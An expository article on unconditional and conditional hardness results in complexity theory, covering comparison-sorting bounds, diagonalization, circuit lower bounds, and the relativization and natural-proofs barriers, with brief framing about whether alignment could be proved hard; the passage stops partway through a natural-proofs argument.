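# Conditional and Unconditional Hardness Results, and What Could Prove a Problem Intrinsically Hard

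## What it means to prove a problem hard

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources are needed to solve a problem. In August 2023, Quanta Magazine described its subject as the "intrinsic difficulty" of problems. Difficulty is intrinsic when it comes from the problem itself, so that no amount of cleverness would remove it. A proof that a problem is hard therefore has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet. Few such proofs exist. Most hardness results depend on an unproved assumption, usually that P ≠ NP (defined below).

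The same question arises for AI alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. People may find alignment hard today because their methods are poor or because no good method exists. Complexity theory has a vocabulary for distinguishing these cases.

### Problems, instances and bounds

In this field, a problem is a general task with infinitely many possible inputs, and an instance is one of those inputs. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of places. A map of Sweden with 24,978 places marked on it is one instance. *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (Eurasia Review, December 2026) tells the history of that instance. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of length 855,597 on March 18, 2003. More than a year later, on May 20, 2004, researchers established that no shorter tour exists, after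 a computation equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine.

This was a large achievement, but it did not change the difficulty of the general problem. Any single instance is trivially easy, because a program can store the right answer and print it quickly. Hardness becomes meaningful when one method must work on all inputs, and we ask how the resources it needs grow with input length.

Jeff Erickson's lecture notes *Lower Bounds* put this in two lines. Write T_A(X) for the running time of algorithm A on input X, and Π for the problem. Then:

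- the worst-case running time of A is T_A(n) = the maximum of T_A(X) over all inputs X of size n;
- the complexity of Π is T_Π(n) = the minimum of T_A(n) over all algorithms A that solve Π.

To prove an upper bound on T_Π(n), it is enough to give one algorithm and bound its running time. A lower bound must hold for every algorithm that solves Π, because T_Π(n) is the minimum over all of them. Decades of failure to find a fast algorithm are some evidence that a problem is hard, but they do not prove a lower bound. They show only that the best known upper bound has stopped improving.

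### How running time grows

Complexity theorists mostly ignore constant factors and look at growth for large n, which they call asymptotic running time. O(f(n)) means "at most some constant times f(n) once n is large", and Ω(f(n)) means "at least some constant times f(n)". The growth rate matters far more than the constant does:

| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
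| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion steps per second, a method that takes n³ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second for n = 100. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 13 days for n = 50 and about 40 trillion years for n = 100. In the same amount of time, a computer a thousand times faster would let the 2ⁿ method handle inputs only about ten units longer, while an n² method could handle inputs about 32 times as long.

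A running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat "polynomial" as a stand-in for "feasible". The convention is rough (a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps is infeasible even for n = 10), but it has worked well for problems that arise in practice.

### P, NP and the question between them

Stephen Cook, whose 1971 paper founded much of this theory, wrote the official statement of the P versus NP problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution. In that statement, *The P versus NP Problem*, Cook (2022) defines P as the class of yes-or-no problems for which some algorithm answers every input of length n within nᵏ + k steps, for some fixed k.

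NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers anyone can check quickly. Each yes input has a certificate, a string of polynomial length that a polynomial-time checking procedure accepts. For a no input, the procedure accepts no string. For example, 7 is a certificate that 91 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers), because 7 divides 91. Similarly, if the question is whether a round trip of length at most B exists, any such trip is a certificate. The definition does not require certificates for no answers. Helsgaun's tour showed at once that a length of 855,597 was achievable, but nobody had a comparably short proof that 855,596 was not.

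Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If P = NP, every yes-or-no problem whose yes answers can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

The two tasks look different in practice. In MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), Michael Sipser of MIT gives the example of a number that is the product of two 97-digit primes. A computer can multiply the primes in practically no time, but recovering them from the product took 80 processors five months. That difference depends on the methods people had, however, and methods can improve. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, but it was 2002 before three computer scientists in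 Kanpur proved that it is also in P.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. In 2021, Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, put the chance that P = NP at 2 to 3%. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. This was a hunch, and the question was still open as of December 3, 2026.

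The AI-produced results of autumn 2026 do not settle P versus NP, and Eurasia Review explains that it would remain a separate question even if they all hold up. In October OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for a central NP problem, which outside complexity theorists were still examining in November. On November 23 both companies announced proofs of a lower bound for an algebraic relative of P versus NP. They have released versions of the proofs checked by Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

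### Reductions, circuits and typical inputs

Complexity theorists rarely study problems one at a time. A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another: a polynomial-time procedure f such that x is a yes input of the first problem exactly when f(x) is a yes input of the second. Suppose the first problem is whether a network of n towns and roads has a round trip that uses only existing roads and visits each town once. Set the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and to 2 otherwise, and ask for a tour of length at most n. A tour has n legs, so it meets the budget only if every leg is a road. Anyone with a fast method for the travelling salesman problem would therefore have a fast method for the road problem too. Read backwards, if the road problem is hard, so is the travelling salesman problem. (Some problems in NP, the NP-complete ones, are such that every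 problem in NP reduces to them.)

A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, usually AND, OR and NOT, with a fixed number of inputs. Its size is the number of gates. For instance, the circuit (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) tests whether two bits a and b differ, and it has size four. Each circuit handles only one input length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so a proof that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size outgrows every polynomial would show that P ≠ NP.

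All the definitions so far concern the worst case. A problem is worst-case hard if every fast method fails on at least some inputs, and average-case hard if every fast method fails on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, because a code must be hard to break for typical keys. Cook points out that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might still have a polynomial-time algorithm that works on "most" inputs, and this could make cryptography impossible.

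### A lower bound worked in full

Sorting is one of the few everyday tasks for which a complete proof of hardness fits on a page. The task is to put a list of n distinct items in increasing order. In the model used here, an algorithm can learn about the items only by comparing two of them to see which is smaller. Only comparisons are counted, and other work, such as moving items or planning the next step, is not.

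Four items (n = 4) can arrive in 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders. All possible runs of a sorting method on these items can be drawn as a tree, called a decision tree. The root is the first comparison. Each comparison has two branches, one for each result, and each branch leads to either another comparison or a leaf, where the run ends and the method outputs an order. The worst-case number of comparisons is the depth of the tree.

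A tree of depth d with two branches at each node has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so a method that makes at most four comparisons has at most 16 leaves, fewer than the 24 possible orders of four items. Two different input orders must therefore end at the same leaf, where the method treats them identically and gets at least one of them wrong. Every correct method thus needs at least five comparisons on some input. Five are enough, because a method can sort two pairs with one comparison each and then merge them with at most three more. Even on average, if all 24 orders are equally likely, no method can use fewer than about 4.67 comparisons.

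For general n the tree needs at least n! leaves, so its depth is at least log₂(n!). The larger half of the factors in n! contains at least n/2 numbers, each at least n/2, so log₂(n!) ≥ (n/2) log₂(n/2), which is Ω(n log n). Merge sort, which repeatedly merges sorted lists, needs O(n log n) comparisons, so no method that sorts by comparisons can beat it by more than a constant factor. For a thousand items the bound is 8,530 comparisons, and merge sort needs at most 8,977.

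The argument doesn't depend on how a method chooses its comparisons, so it applies to every method, known or not yet invented, that gets information about the items only by comparing them.

### How radix sort escapes

That proviso is doing a lot of work. Suppose the items are whole numbers and the program may read their digits. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Linear-Time Sorting* (2011) gives the example of the list 329, 457, 657, 839, 436, 720, 355. Radix sort drops the numbers into piles by their last digit, collects the piles in order, then does the same for the middle digit and the first, always keeping numbers within a pile in the order in which they arrived:

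- after the last digit: 720, 355, 436, 457, 657, 329, 839;
- after the middle digit: 720, 329, 436, 839, 355, 457, 657;
- after the first digit: 329, 355, 436, 457, 657, 720, 839.

The program has sorted the list without comparing any two numbers, so the comparison bound of 13 for seven items does not apply.

Sorting by digit grows more slowly than n log n if the number of piles grows with the list. With n piles, each pass takes O(n) steps, and numbers no larger than nᶜ, for a fixed c, have about c digits in base n, so the total is O(n) steps. With only ten piles, the total would still grow at least as fast as n log n, because n distinct numbers need at least about log₁₀ n digits each, and each digit requires a pass. The method works only for keys of limited size that a program can split into digits.

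Radix sort does not refute the theorem, because it takes steps that the comparison model does not allow. A model of computation specifies which steps a method may take and how those steps are counted, and the theorem applies only to the comparison model. *Lower Bounds* points out that "all algorithms" has no formal definition, so anyone who proves a lower bound must first say which algorithms it covers. As the lecturer says in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Counting Sort, Radix Sort, Lower Bounds for Sorting*, "we can always change the model," and doing so can greatly change the bound. For example, finding the largest of n items takes n − 1 comparisons, but about log₂ n questions are enough if any yes-or-no question is allowed, such as "Is the position of the largest item odd?"

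Some conclusions depend less on the model of computation than others. The standard model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Cook explains that it can generally simulate more efficient models while at most squaring or cubing the running time. That increase can hide the difference between n and n log n, but a polynomial squared or cubed is still a polynomial, so P is the same across a wide range of models. Quantum computers may be an exception, because Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for factoring, and no such algorithm is known for Turing machines.

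### Unconditional, conditional, and the case of alignment

The sorting bound is an unconditional result, which means that it depends on no unproved hypothesis. "If P ≠ NP, then no polynomial-time algorithm solves the travelling salesman problem" is a conditional result. This theorem is proved, but its conclusion holds only if P ≠ NP, and nobody knows whether that is true. Results also differ in how wide a class of methods they cover. The sorting bound covers a narrow class, while the travelling salesman result covers every algorithm that a Turing machine can run. Some results are both unconditional and wide, such as Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it eventually halts, but there are few of these for the problems people most want to solve.

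Alignment, as defined above, is not yet a problem in the technical sense. Proving a lower bound requires specifying the instances, what counts as success, and which resource to count, such as computing time or hours of human judgement. A single AI system is a single instance, so a theorem about how the required resources grow over an infinite family of systems may not apply to the one about to be deployed. A lower bound also covers only the class of methods it is proved for. A proof that no amount of testing from the outside can reveal what a system pursues would not rule out methods that inspect its internal workings, just as the lower bound for comparison sorting does not apply to radix sort, which reads digits.

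A theorem showing that alignment is hard regardless of effort would have to establish that it takes more effort than people could put in, or that no finite effort is enough. Showing that alignment is hard regardless of method would require a model that covers every workable method. It is an open question whether any theorem about alignment could do both without relying on a hypothesis as doubtful as its conclusion.

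## Lower bounds proved without assumptions

Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem is the oldest unconditional hardness result. The problem is to decide whether a given program would eventually stop on a given input. His method, diagonalization, later gave the strongest known lower bounds for ordinary running time.

### Diagonalization

If some program H solved the halting problem, a programmer could write a program D that takes a program text p and runs H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D. Therefore no such H can exist.

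Diagonalization is named after the diagonal of an infinite table with a row for each program and a column for each program text. Each cell records whether the program stops on that text. D reverses every entry on the diagonal, so its behaviour differs from every row in at least one cell.

The argument does not depend on how H works or how long it runs, so neither a cleverer method nor more computing time would help. Rice's theorem extends the conclusion from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Single instances can still be easy. For example, a program without loops or recursion always halts.

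In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns added a time limit to the argument and proved the time hierarchy theorem, which is roughly that programs with more time can solve strictly more problems. In one example, the input is the text of a program M, padded to length n with a meaningless comment. If M answers yes or no on this padded text within 2ⁿ steps, the correct output is the opposite of M's answer; otherwise it is "no". A program can solve this problem by simulating M for 2ⁿ steps. The simulation is only moderately slower than M itself, so the problem belongs to EXP, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in 2^(nᶜ) steps for some constant c.

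Suppose that some program Q solved it in polynomial time, say within n¹⁰ + 10 steps. We can pad the text of Q until its length n is at least 59, so that 2ⁿ exceeds n¹⁰ + 10. Q then answers on its own text within the limit of 2ⁿ steps, so the correct output is the opposite of Q's answer, and Q is wrong. The same argument works for any other polynomial. Hence P ≠ EXP. This theorem depends on no unproven assumption and covers every algorithm a Turing machine can run.

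### Counting circuits

Diagonalization relies on giving a method its own text as input. A circuit family may have no finite text, because it can use an unrelated circuit for each input length. In 1949, Claude Shannon used a counting argument instead to prove that some functions require large circuits.

A function of n bits assigns yes or no to each of 2ⁿ inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. For ten bits that is about 10³⁰⁸. Suppose a circuit has s gates, each computing one of the 16 functions of two bits. Each of a gate's two inputs has at most n + s possible sources, so there are at most (16(n + s)²)ˢ such circuits. With ten inputs and 50 gates, the bound is 57,600⁵⁰, or about 10²³⁸. Since each circuit computes only one function, fewer than one in 10⁷⁰ functions of ten bits has a circuit of 50 gates.

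The general bound follows from comparing logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of the number of circuits with s gates is s(4 + 2 log₂(n + s)), and that of the number of functions is 2ⁿ. If s = 2ⁿ/(2n), the first is smaller by about 2ⁿ(log₂ n − 1)/n, which grows without limit, so almost every function needs more than 2ⁿ/(2n) gates. A more careful count, which treats circuits that differ only in the numbering of their gates as the same, raises the bound to about 2ⁿ/n. Oleg Lupanov later showed that about 2ⁿ/n gates are enough for any function, so most functions need nearly as many gates as any function can.

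But Shannon's argument gives no example of a hard function, because it only compares the number of functions with the number of small circuits. We can define one by listing all the tables of 2ⁿ answers in order and taking the first that no circuit of 2ⁿ/(2n) gates computes. The obvious way to find that table is to check each candidate against every small circuit, which is hopeless even for ten-bit inputs. Researchers want an explicit function, usually meaning one in P or NP. In *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size*, Chen, Hirahara and Ren (2024) placed a function of nearly maximal hardness in a class where an exponential-time checker decides between a certificate for "yes" and a rival certificate for "no". Their result is more specific than Shannon's, but the class is still far above NP.

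### Parity and shallow circuits

Some explicit functions have large lower bounds for weaker kinds of circuit. The best-studied example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1. Its lower bounds are for circuits whose depth d, the number of layers, stays fixed as n grows. The AND and OR gates in these circuits can take any number of inputs, and NOT gates on the input bits are not counted.

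The depth-two case is easy to prove by hand. In an OR of ANDs, each AND is a condition such as "bit 1 is 1 and bit 4 is 0". If a condition left out some bit, flipping that bit would change the parity but keep the condition true, so the circuit would output 1 for both inputs and be wrong on one of them. Each AND must therefore mention all n bits, so it is true for only one input. The circuit needs one AND for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs with odd parity, or 524,288 for 20 bits.

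For greater depth, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser introduced the random restriction, which fixes most of the input bits to random values and leaves the others free. Miklós Ajtai reached the same lower bound independently in 1983. A restriction greatly simplifies a shallow circuit, since a single 0 input makes an AND gate constantly 0 and a single 1 makes an OR gate constantly 1. It barely changes parity, because the restricted function is still the parity of the free bits or its negation.

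Johan Håstad made this precise in 1986 with the switching lemma. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) uses the following version. Take an OR of ANDs in which each AND depends on at most w bits, and leave a random fraction σ of the bits free, with σ < 1/5. The probability that the restricted function needs a decision tree deeper than t is at most (10σw)ᵗ. (The tree now tests one bit at each node.) With w = 10, σ = 1/200 and t = 20, the probability is at most one in a million.

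The rest of the proof removes the layers one at a time:

- A function with a shallow decision tree is both an OR of small ANDs and an AND of small ORs, so the two bottom layers can switch places.
- After the switch, the upper of these two layers has the same type of gate as the layer above it. The two merge, and the circuit has lost a layer.
- If the circuit is small, it has few pieces at the bottom, so some restriction works for all of them at once.
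- After d − 2 rounds only two layers remain, and each bottom gate mentions fewer bits than are still free. By the depth-two argument such a circuit cannot compute parity.

The circuit must therefore have been large to begin with. Håstad's lower bound is 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates, where c > 0 depends only on d. It is optimal up to the constant c. At depth three, for example, splitting the bits into √n groups gives a circuit for parity of size 2^(O(√n)).

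Wesonga's proof, dated September 22, 2026, is machine-checked. He chose the strategy and definitions, and directed AI coding agents that wrote much of the Lean code.

For almost four decades, no explicit function was known to need asymptotically more gates than Håstad's bound. In October 2026, OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics included a function in P that needs more than 2^(A√n) gates at depth three for every constant A, once n is large enough. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of that release, lists the result with 179 Lean files. It also explains that the argument depends on a property that parity lacks. An argument that applied to parity would be wrong, because parity has depth-three circuits that small. Nikolai Chukhin soon strengthened the bound and extended it to every fixed depth. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and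 Zhong, 2026), a preprint of October 18, raised it to 2^(c·(n log n)^(1/(d−1))) at depth d.

Li and Zhong also prove average-case hardness for one of their functions. On uniformly random inputs, a depth-three circuit with at most 2^(n^(2/5)) gates can beat random guessing only by an amount that shrinks like 2^(−c·n^(1/5)·log n).

Leslie Valiant showed that a large enough depth-three bound would also imply a bound for stronger circuits. If the exponent in the depth-three bound for an explicit function grows faster than n/log log n, then circuits of logarithmic depth with ordinary two-input gates need more than linear size to compute that function. For n equal to a million, ignoring constants, n/log log n is about 230,000, while the exponent in the new result is about 4,500.

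Parity is very easy to compute. A four-gate circuit tests whether two bits differ, and a chain of n − 1 copies of it computes the parity of n bits with 4(n − 1) gates.

### Clique without negation

A clique is a set of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. Deciding whether a graph with n vertices contains a clique of k vertices is NP-complete, so a lower bound for this problem would seem more useful than one for parity. Adding an edge never destroys a clique, so monotone circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates, can solve the problem. In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that monotone circuits for clique need superpolynomial size for suitable k, and two years later Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana improved the bound to exponential.

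Razborov tested circuits on two families of graphs. Each "yes" graph consists of one k-clique and no other edges. Each "no" graph is built by colouring the vertices at random with k − 1 colours and joining every two vertices of different colours. It has no k-clique, because a k-clique would need k colours.

He then approximated the output of each gate by a short list of small vertex sets. The approximation is true if at least one set in the list is a clique. At an OR gate, he merged the two lists. If the result was too long, he replaced several sets that overlap in the same core with that core, which makes the approximation accept a few more "no" graphs. At an AND gate, he combined the sets into unions and dropped those that were too large, which makes it reject a few more "yes" graphs. Each gate adds errors on only a tiny share of the test graphs.

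At the output, however, such a list must be badly wrong. An empty list rejects every "yes" graph, and a list with even one small set accepts a large share of the "no" graphs, since a few vertices will often all have different colours. If the total error is large and each gate adds very little, there must be a great many gates. Wesonga cites Thiemann's 2022 formalization of a superpolynomial bound of this type in Isabelle, another proof checker.

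This result does not imply P ≠ NP, because NOT gates can make circuits for some monotone functions much smaller. In the same year, Razborov showed that monotone circuits need superpolynomial size for perfect matching, the problem of pairing off all the vertices of a graph along its edges, even though perfect matching is in P. Subtraction can similarly reduce the size of arithmetic circuits. *Negations are powerful even in small depth* (2025) gives, for every constant k, polynomials of degree k in n variables that three-layer arithmetic circuits compute with size O(n(log n)²), while monotone arithmetic circuits, which cannot subtract, need size at least (n/k)^Ω(k). A monotone lower bound is therefore little evidence that a problem is hard for circuits in general.

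### The record for general circuits

When depth and gate types are unrestricted, the known lower bounds for explicit functions shrink to a small multiple of n. They are proved by gate elimination, which fixes one input bit of a circuit at a time to a constant and simplifies the circuit. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input becomes constant, so gates that take its output as input can be simplified too. If at every step some choice of input and value removes at least three gates, and the function stays complicated enough for nearly n steps, the original circuit must have had at least about 3n gates. XOR gates are the main obstacle, because fixing one of their inputs never makes the output constant. For circuits without XOR gates or their negations, the best known bound has been 5n − o(n) since 2002, where o(n) is a term that becomes negligible compared with n.

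Circuit lower bounds have improved slowly when all two-input gates are allowed. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) traces the progress from the 2.5n bound of Larry Stockmeyer and Wolfgang Paul to Norbert Blum's 3n. More than thirty years after Blum's result, *A better-than-3n lower bound for the circuit complexity of an explicit function*, by Find, Golovnev and colleagues, proved a bound of (3 + 1/86)n − o(n). Li and Yang reached 3.1n − o(n) in 2022.

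That record has since been broken. In 2026 Mishra and Santhanam announced a larger bound for a function in P, in what Li and Zhong describe as a recent preprint. Accounts of the bound differ. Li and Zhong put it at 3.5n − o(n), as does *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026), while Yianni and Allahyar, writing in November, put it at 4n − O(log n). A revised version of the preprint would explain the difference.

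For the problems people most want to understand, the bounds are lower still. One is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Its input is a list of clauses, each an OR of three variables or negated variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Yianni and Allahyar prove that, for one natural binary encoding, 3-SAT needs at least about (17/7)n gates, or 2.43n. The previous bound for that encoding was n − 1. They give XOR-type gates weight 7 and all other two-input gates weight 4, and show that each fixed input can lower the total weight by 14, after some bookkeeping. A separate algebraic argument shows that nearly n gates must have weight 4. Raising their weight to 7 adds about 3n to the 14n from the first argument, so seven times the number of gates is at least about 17n. The proof has been checked in Lean.

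Beside the other bounds, the record looks like this:

| Circuits covered | Function | Gates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Depth d, AND and OR gates | parity of n bits | 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) |
| Any depth, no NOT gates | clique, graph with n vertices | exponential in a power of n |
| All circuits | almost every function of n bits | about 2ⁿ/n |
| All circuits | best explicit function in P | 3.5n or 4n |

P/poly is the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits. Proving NP ⊄ P/poly, which would imply P ≠ NP, requires a superpolynomial lower bound for a problem in NP. For inputs of a thousand bits, a bound of 4n guarantees only about 4,000 gates, while Shannon's argument gives about 10²⁹⁸ for a typical function. Gate elimination is unlikely to close this gap, because a superlinear bound would require each fixed input to remove more gates as n grows, and the case analysis covers only a few gates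 close to the input.

Known circuit lower bounds are hardly better for much harder problems. The class E^NP contains the problems that a program can solve in 2^(O(n)) steps if it can also call a solver that answers any NP problem in one step. Chukhin and colleagues report that no superlinear circuit lower bound was known even for this class until autumn 2026. The first one follows from the fast 3-SAT algorithm that OpenAI announced in October. The proof uses a link between satisfiability algorithms and lower bounds that Ryan Williams had used in 2010 to prove a lower bound against ACC⁰, a class of constant-depth circuits with extra counting gates. If the algorithm is correct, some problem in E^NP needs on the order of n√(log n) gates at infinitely many input lengths. It is still unknown whether any problem in the class needs n log n gates.

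### Either-or theorems

Sometimes it is possible to prove that at least one of two problems is hard without finding out which. P ≠ EXP already has a consequence of this form. Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in EXP, because a program can try all the certificates. Since the two ends of this chain differ, either P ≠ NP or NP ≠ EXP. (Most researchers expect both.)

Chukhin and colleagues proved a much less obvious theorem of this kind in November 2026. At least one of the following holds:

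- Some problem in NE needs Boolean circuits with at least 2ⁿ/(2n) gates, close to Shannon's maximum. NE contains the problems whose yes answers have certificates that a program can check in 2^(O(n)) steps.
- VP⁰ ≠ VNP⁰ over the integers. This is a variant of the algebraic conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which states roughly that some sums of exponentially many easy terms need superpolynomially many additions and multiplications. In this variant the circuits may contain only the constants 1 and −1.

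The proof uses polynomial identity testing, the problem of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit computes the zero polynomial, meaning that all its terms cancel. Testing the circuit at random values works well. If a nonzero polynomial has degree 10 and each variable takes a random value from a thousand possibilities, the result is zero at most 1% of the time. But the best known deterministic methods for general circuits take exponential time. In 2004 Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed that a sufficiently fast deterministic test would give an either-or lower bound. The new theorem is unconditional because its proof needs identity tests only for special polynomials, for which the paper gives a fast enough deterministic test.

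Assume that VP⁰ = VNP⁰. The aim is then to show that the NE lower bound must hold.

1. Encode a Boolean function as a polynomial with one term for each input on which the function is true. For "a or b", use variables x₀ and x₁ for the two values of a, and y₀ and y₁ for those of b. The polynomial is x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁. A function that is never true gives the zero polynomial.
2. By the assumption, these polynomials have small arithmetic circuits. A nondeterministic program, which may guess and then check, guesses the circuits.
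3. It checks them by fixing input bits one at a time. The polynomial of a function must equal the sum of the polynomials for its two restricted versions, and each such equation is an identity to test.
4. To test an identity, it computes the sum of the squares of the coefficients, which is zero only if every coefficient is zero. A clever order of summation takes roughly 2^(5n/6) steps where listing all the coefficients would take 2ⁿ. For n = 60, that is about a thousand times fewer.

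The program can therefore certify that a Boolean circuit is never true in less time than it takes to try every input. Earlier work by Williams and others shows that a speed-up like this implies that NE contains a hard problem. So if the algebraic separation fails, the NE lower bound holds.

Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, found the proof of the main theorem, building on techniques the human authors had developed. The authors rewrote the proofs and report that they verified them.

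Either alternative would be a great advance, and the NE bound would also imply that for each fixed k, some problem in NP needs more than nᵏ gates. This is weaker than NP ⊄ P/poly, because a different problem might be needed for each k. However, Chukhin and colleagues show that the algebraic separation follows from VP ≠ VNP over any single field, such as the rational numbers. If the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on November 23 stand, the algebraic alternative is true, and the theorem implies nothing about whether the NE bound holds.

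### Why the hard problems are mostly artificial

The problem used above to prove P ≠ EXP was constructed only so that no fast program could solve it. A few natural problems are as hard, because they can encode exponentially long computations. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that every problem in EXP reduces to deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n × n board. No polynomial-time algorithm for this exists, whether or not P = NP. Their proof works because a game on a large board can last exponentially many moves. The travelling salesman problem, however, is in NP, and nobody knows how to encode an exponentially long computation in a problem with short certificates. Doing so would prove NP = EXP, and therefore P ≠ NP.

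Counting arguments fail on natural problems for a different reason. A typical function of n bits has no description much shorter than its full table of 2ⁿ answers. Any problem that people can state in a paragraph is therefore atypical, and what holds for almost all functions may not hold for it.

The proofs for restricted circuits apply to explicit problems, but they rely on a specific weakness of those circuits, such as too few layers or the lack of negation, that ordinary programs don't have. Parity and perfect matching can therefore be provably hard for one kind of circuit and easy in practice. People want to solve clique and 3-SAT and believe they are hard, but the superpolynomial lower bounds proved for them apply only to methods much weaker than an ordinary program.

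## Why known proof methods cannot settle P versus NP

Diagonalization separates P from EXP, and random restrictions show that parity is hard for shallow circuits, but neither method has separated P from NP. Since 1975, complexity theorists have proved several theorems, called barriers, that help explain why. Each describes a feature common to a family of proofs and shows that no proof with that feature can settle P versus NP.

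### Relativization

An oracle is a set of strings, A, that programs can query. A program with oracle A can check in one step whether any string it writes down belongs to A, however hard that would be to compute. P^A is the class of yes-or-no problems that such programs can solve in polynomial time, and NP^A is the class of yes-or-no problems whose certificates they can check in polynomial time.

An oracle is a hypothetical tool for testing proofs. A proof relativizes if it still works when every program in it is given the same oracle. For example, the proof that P ≠ EXP constructs a program that simulates a program M for 2ⁿ steps and outputs the opposite of M's answer. If M consults an oracle A, the simulator can consult A too, and the rest of the proof works unchanged, so P^A ≠ EXP^A for every A.

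*Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) gives one oracle for which P and NP are equal and another for which they differ.

For the first, A can be any complete problem for PSPACE, the class of problems that programs can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Complete means that A is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. A program with polynomial memory can solve any problem in NP^A by trying the certificates one at a time, reusing the same memory, and computing the oracle's answers itself. So NP^A is contained in PSPACE. A program with oracle A can solve any problem in PSPACE by translating it into a question about A and making one query, so PSPACE is contained in P^A. Therefore P^A = NP^A, which means that certificates no longer help when the oracle is this powerful.

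The second oracle, B, comes with a problem designed for it: given a string of n zeros, decide whether B contains any string of length n. The problem is in NP^B, because a string of that length in B is a certificate that one query can check. The construction goes through a list of all polynomial-time programs and makes each of them fail on at least one input:

1. Take the next program on the list, and suppose that it always stops within n³ + 3 steps.
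2. Choose a length n for which this limit is below 2ⁿ and which no earlier run could have reached. If the earlier runs involved only shorter strings, n = 10 is large enough, since 1,003 is less than 1,024.
3. Run the program on ten zeros, using B as built so far. It can make at most 1,003 queries, so at least 21 of the 1,024 strings of length ten remain unqueried.
4. If the program answers "yes", leave all strings of length ten out of B. If it answers "no", add one of the unqueried strings. The program's answer is wrong in both cases, and the added string does not affect its run.
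5. Use only strings longer than 1,024 bits for the remaining programs. The program from step 1 could not write such a string in 1,003 steps, so later additions cannot change its answer.

Every polynomial-time program is therefore wrong on some input, and P^B ≠ NP^B.

A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also prove P^A ≠ NP^A, and a relativizing proof that P = NP would also prove P^B = NP^B. Both conclusions are false, so any proof in either direction must use some fact that fails for at least one oracle. Baker and colleagues concluded that ordinary diagonalization was probably inadequate and that studying specific, natural problems was more promising. They also pointed out that the theorem depends on how programs access the oracle. Paul Morris had observed that if programs must read the oracle from a tape that lists its strings in order, P = NP would imply P^X = NP^X for every oracle X.

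### Natural proofs

Researchers proved the circuit lower bounds of the 1980s by examining how gates work, so relativization did not seem to limit their methods. For some years, these methods looked like a possible way to prove P ≠ NP. Razborov and Rudich (1997), in *Natural Proofs*, found a different obstacle.

A function of n bits is a truth table with 2ⁿ entries. Razborov and Rudich observed that a typical circuit lower bound uses some property of truth tables. The proof shows that functions with the property need large circuits, and then that the target function has it. They defined three conditions on such a property:

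- It is constructive if a program can decide whether a given table has it in time polynomial in the length of the table, 2ⁿ.
- It is large if at least one in 2^(cn) of all tables have it, for some constant c.
- It is useful against polynomial-size circuits if every family of functions with the property needs circuits of superpolynomial size.

A proof is natural if it relies on a property that meets all three conditions.

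The parity proof is natural in this sense, except that its property is useful only against shallow circuits. For functions of ten bits, the property might be that fixing any five bits never makes the function constant. There are 8,064 ways to fix five bits (252 choices of bits times 32 settings), and each leaves a table of 32 entries, so a program can quickly check them all. Parity and almost all other functions have the property. A random table of 32 entries is constant with probability 1 in 2³¹, so fewer than one function in 200,000 lacks the property.

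Largeness is difficult to avoid. One common strategy assigns a number μ(f) to every function f, with μ at most 1 for a single variable or its negation, and μ(f AND g) and μ(f OR g) at most μ(f) + μ(g). The number μ(f) is then a lower bound on the size of any formula for f (a circuit in which each gate's output is used only once). Razborov and Rudich prove that if μ(f) = t for even one function f, then at least a quarter of all functions have μ at least t/4. To see why, take any function g and write

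f = (g AND (NOT g XOR f)) OR (NOT g AND (g XOR f)).

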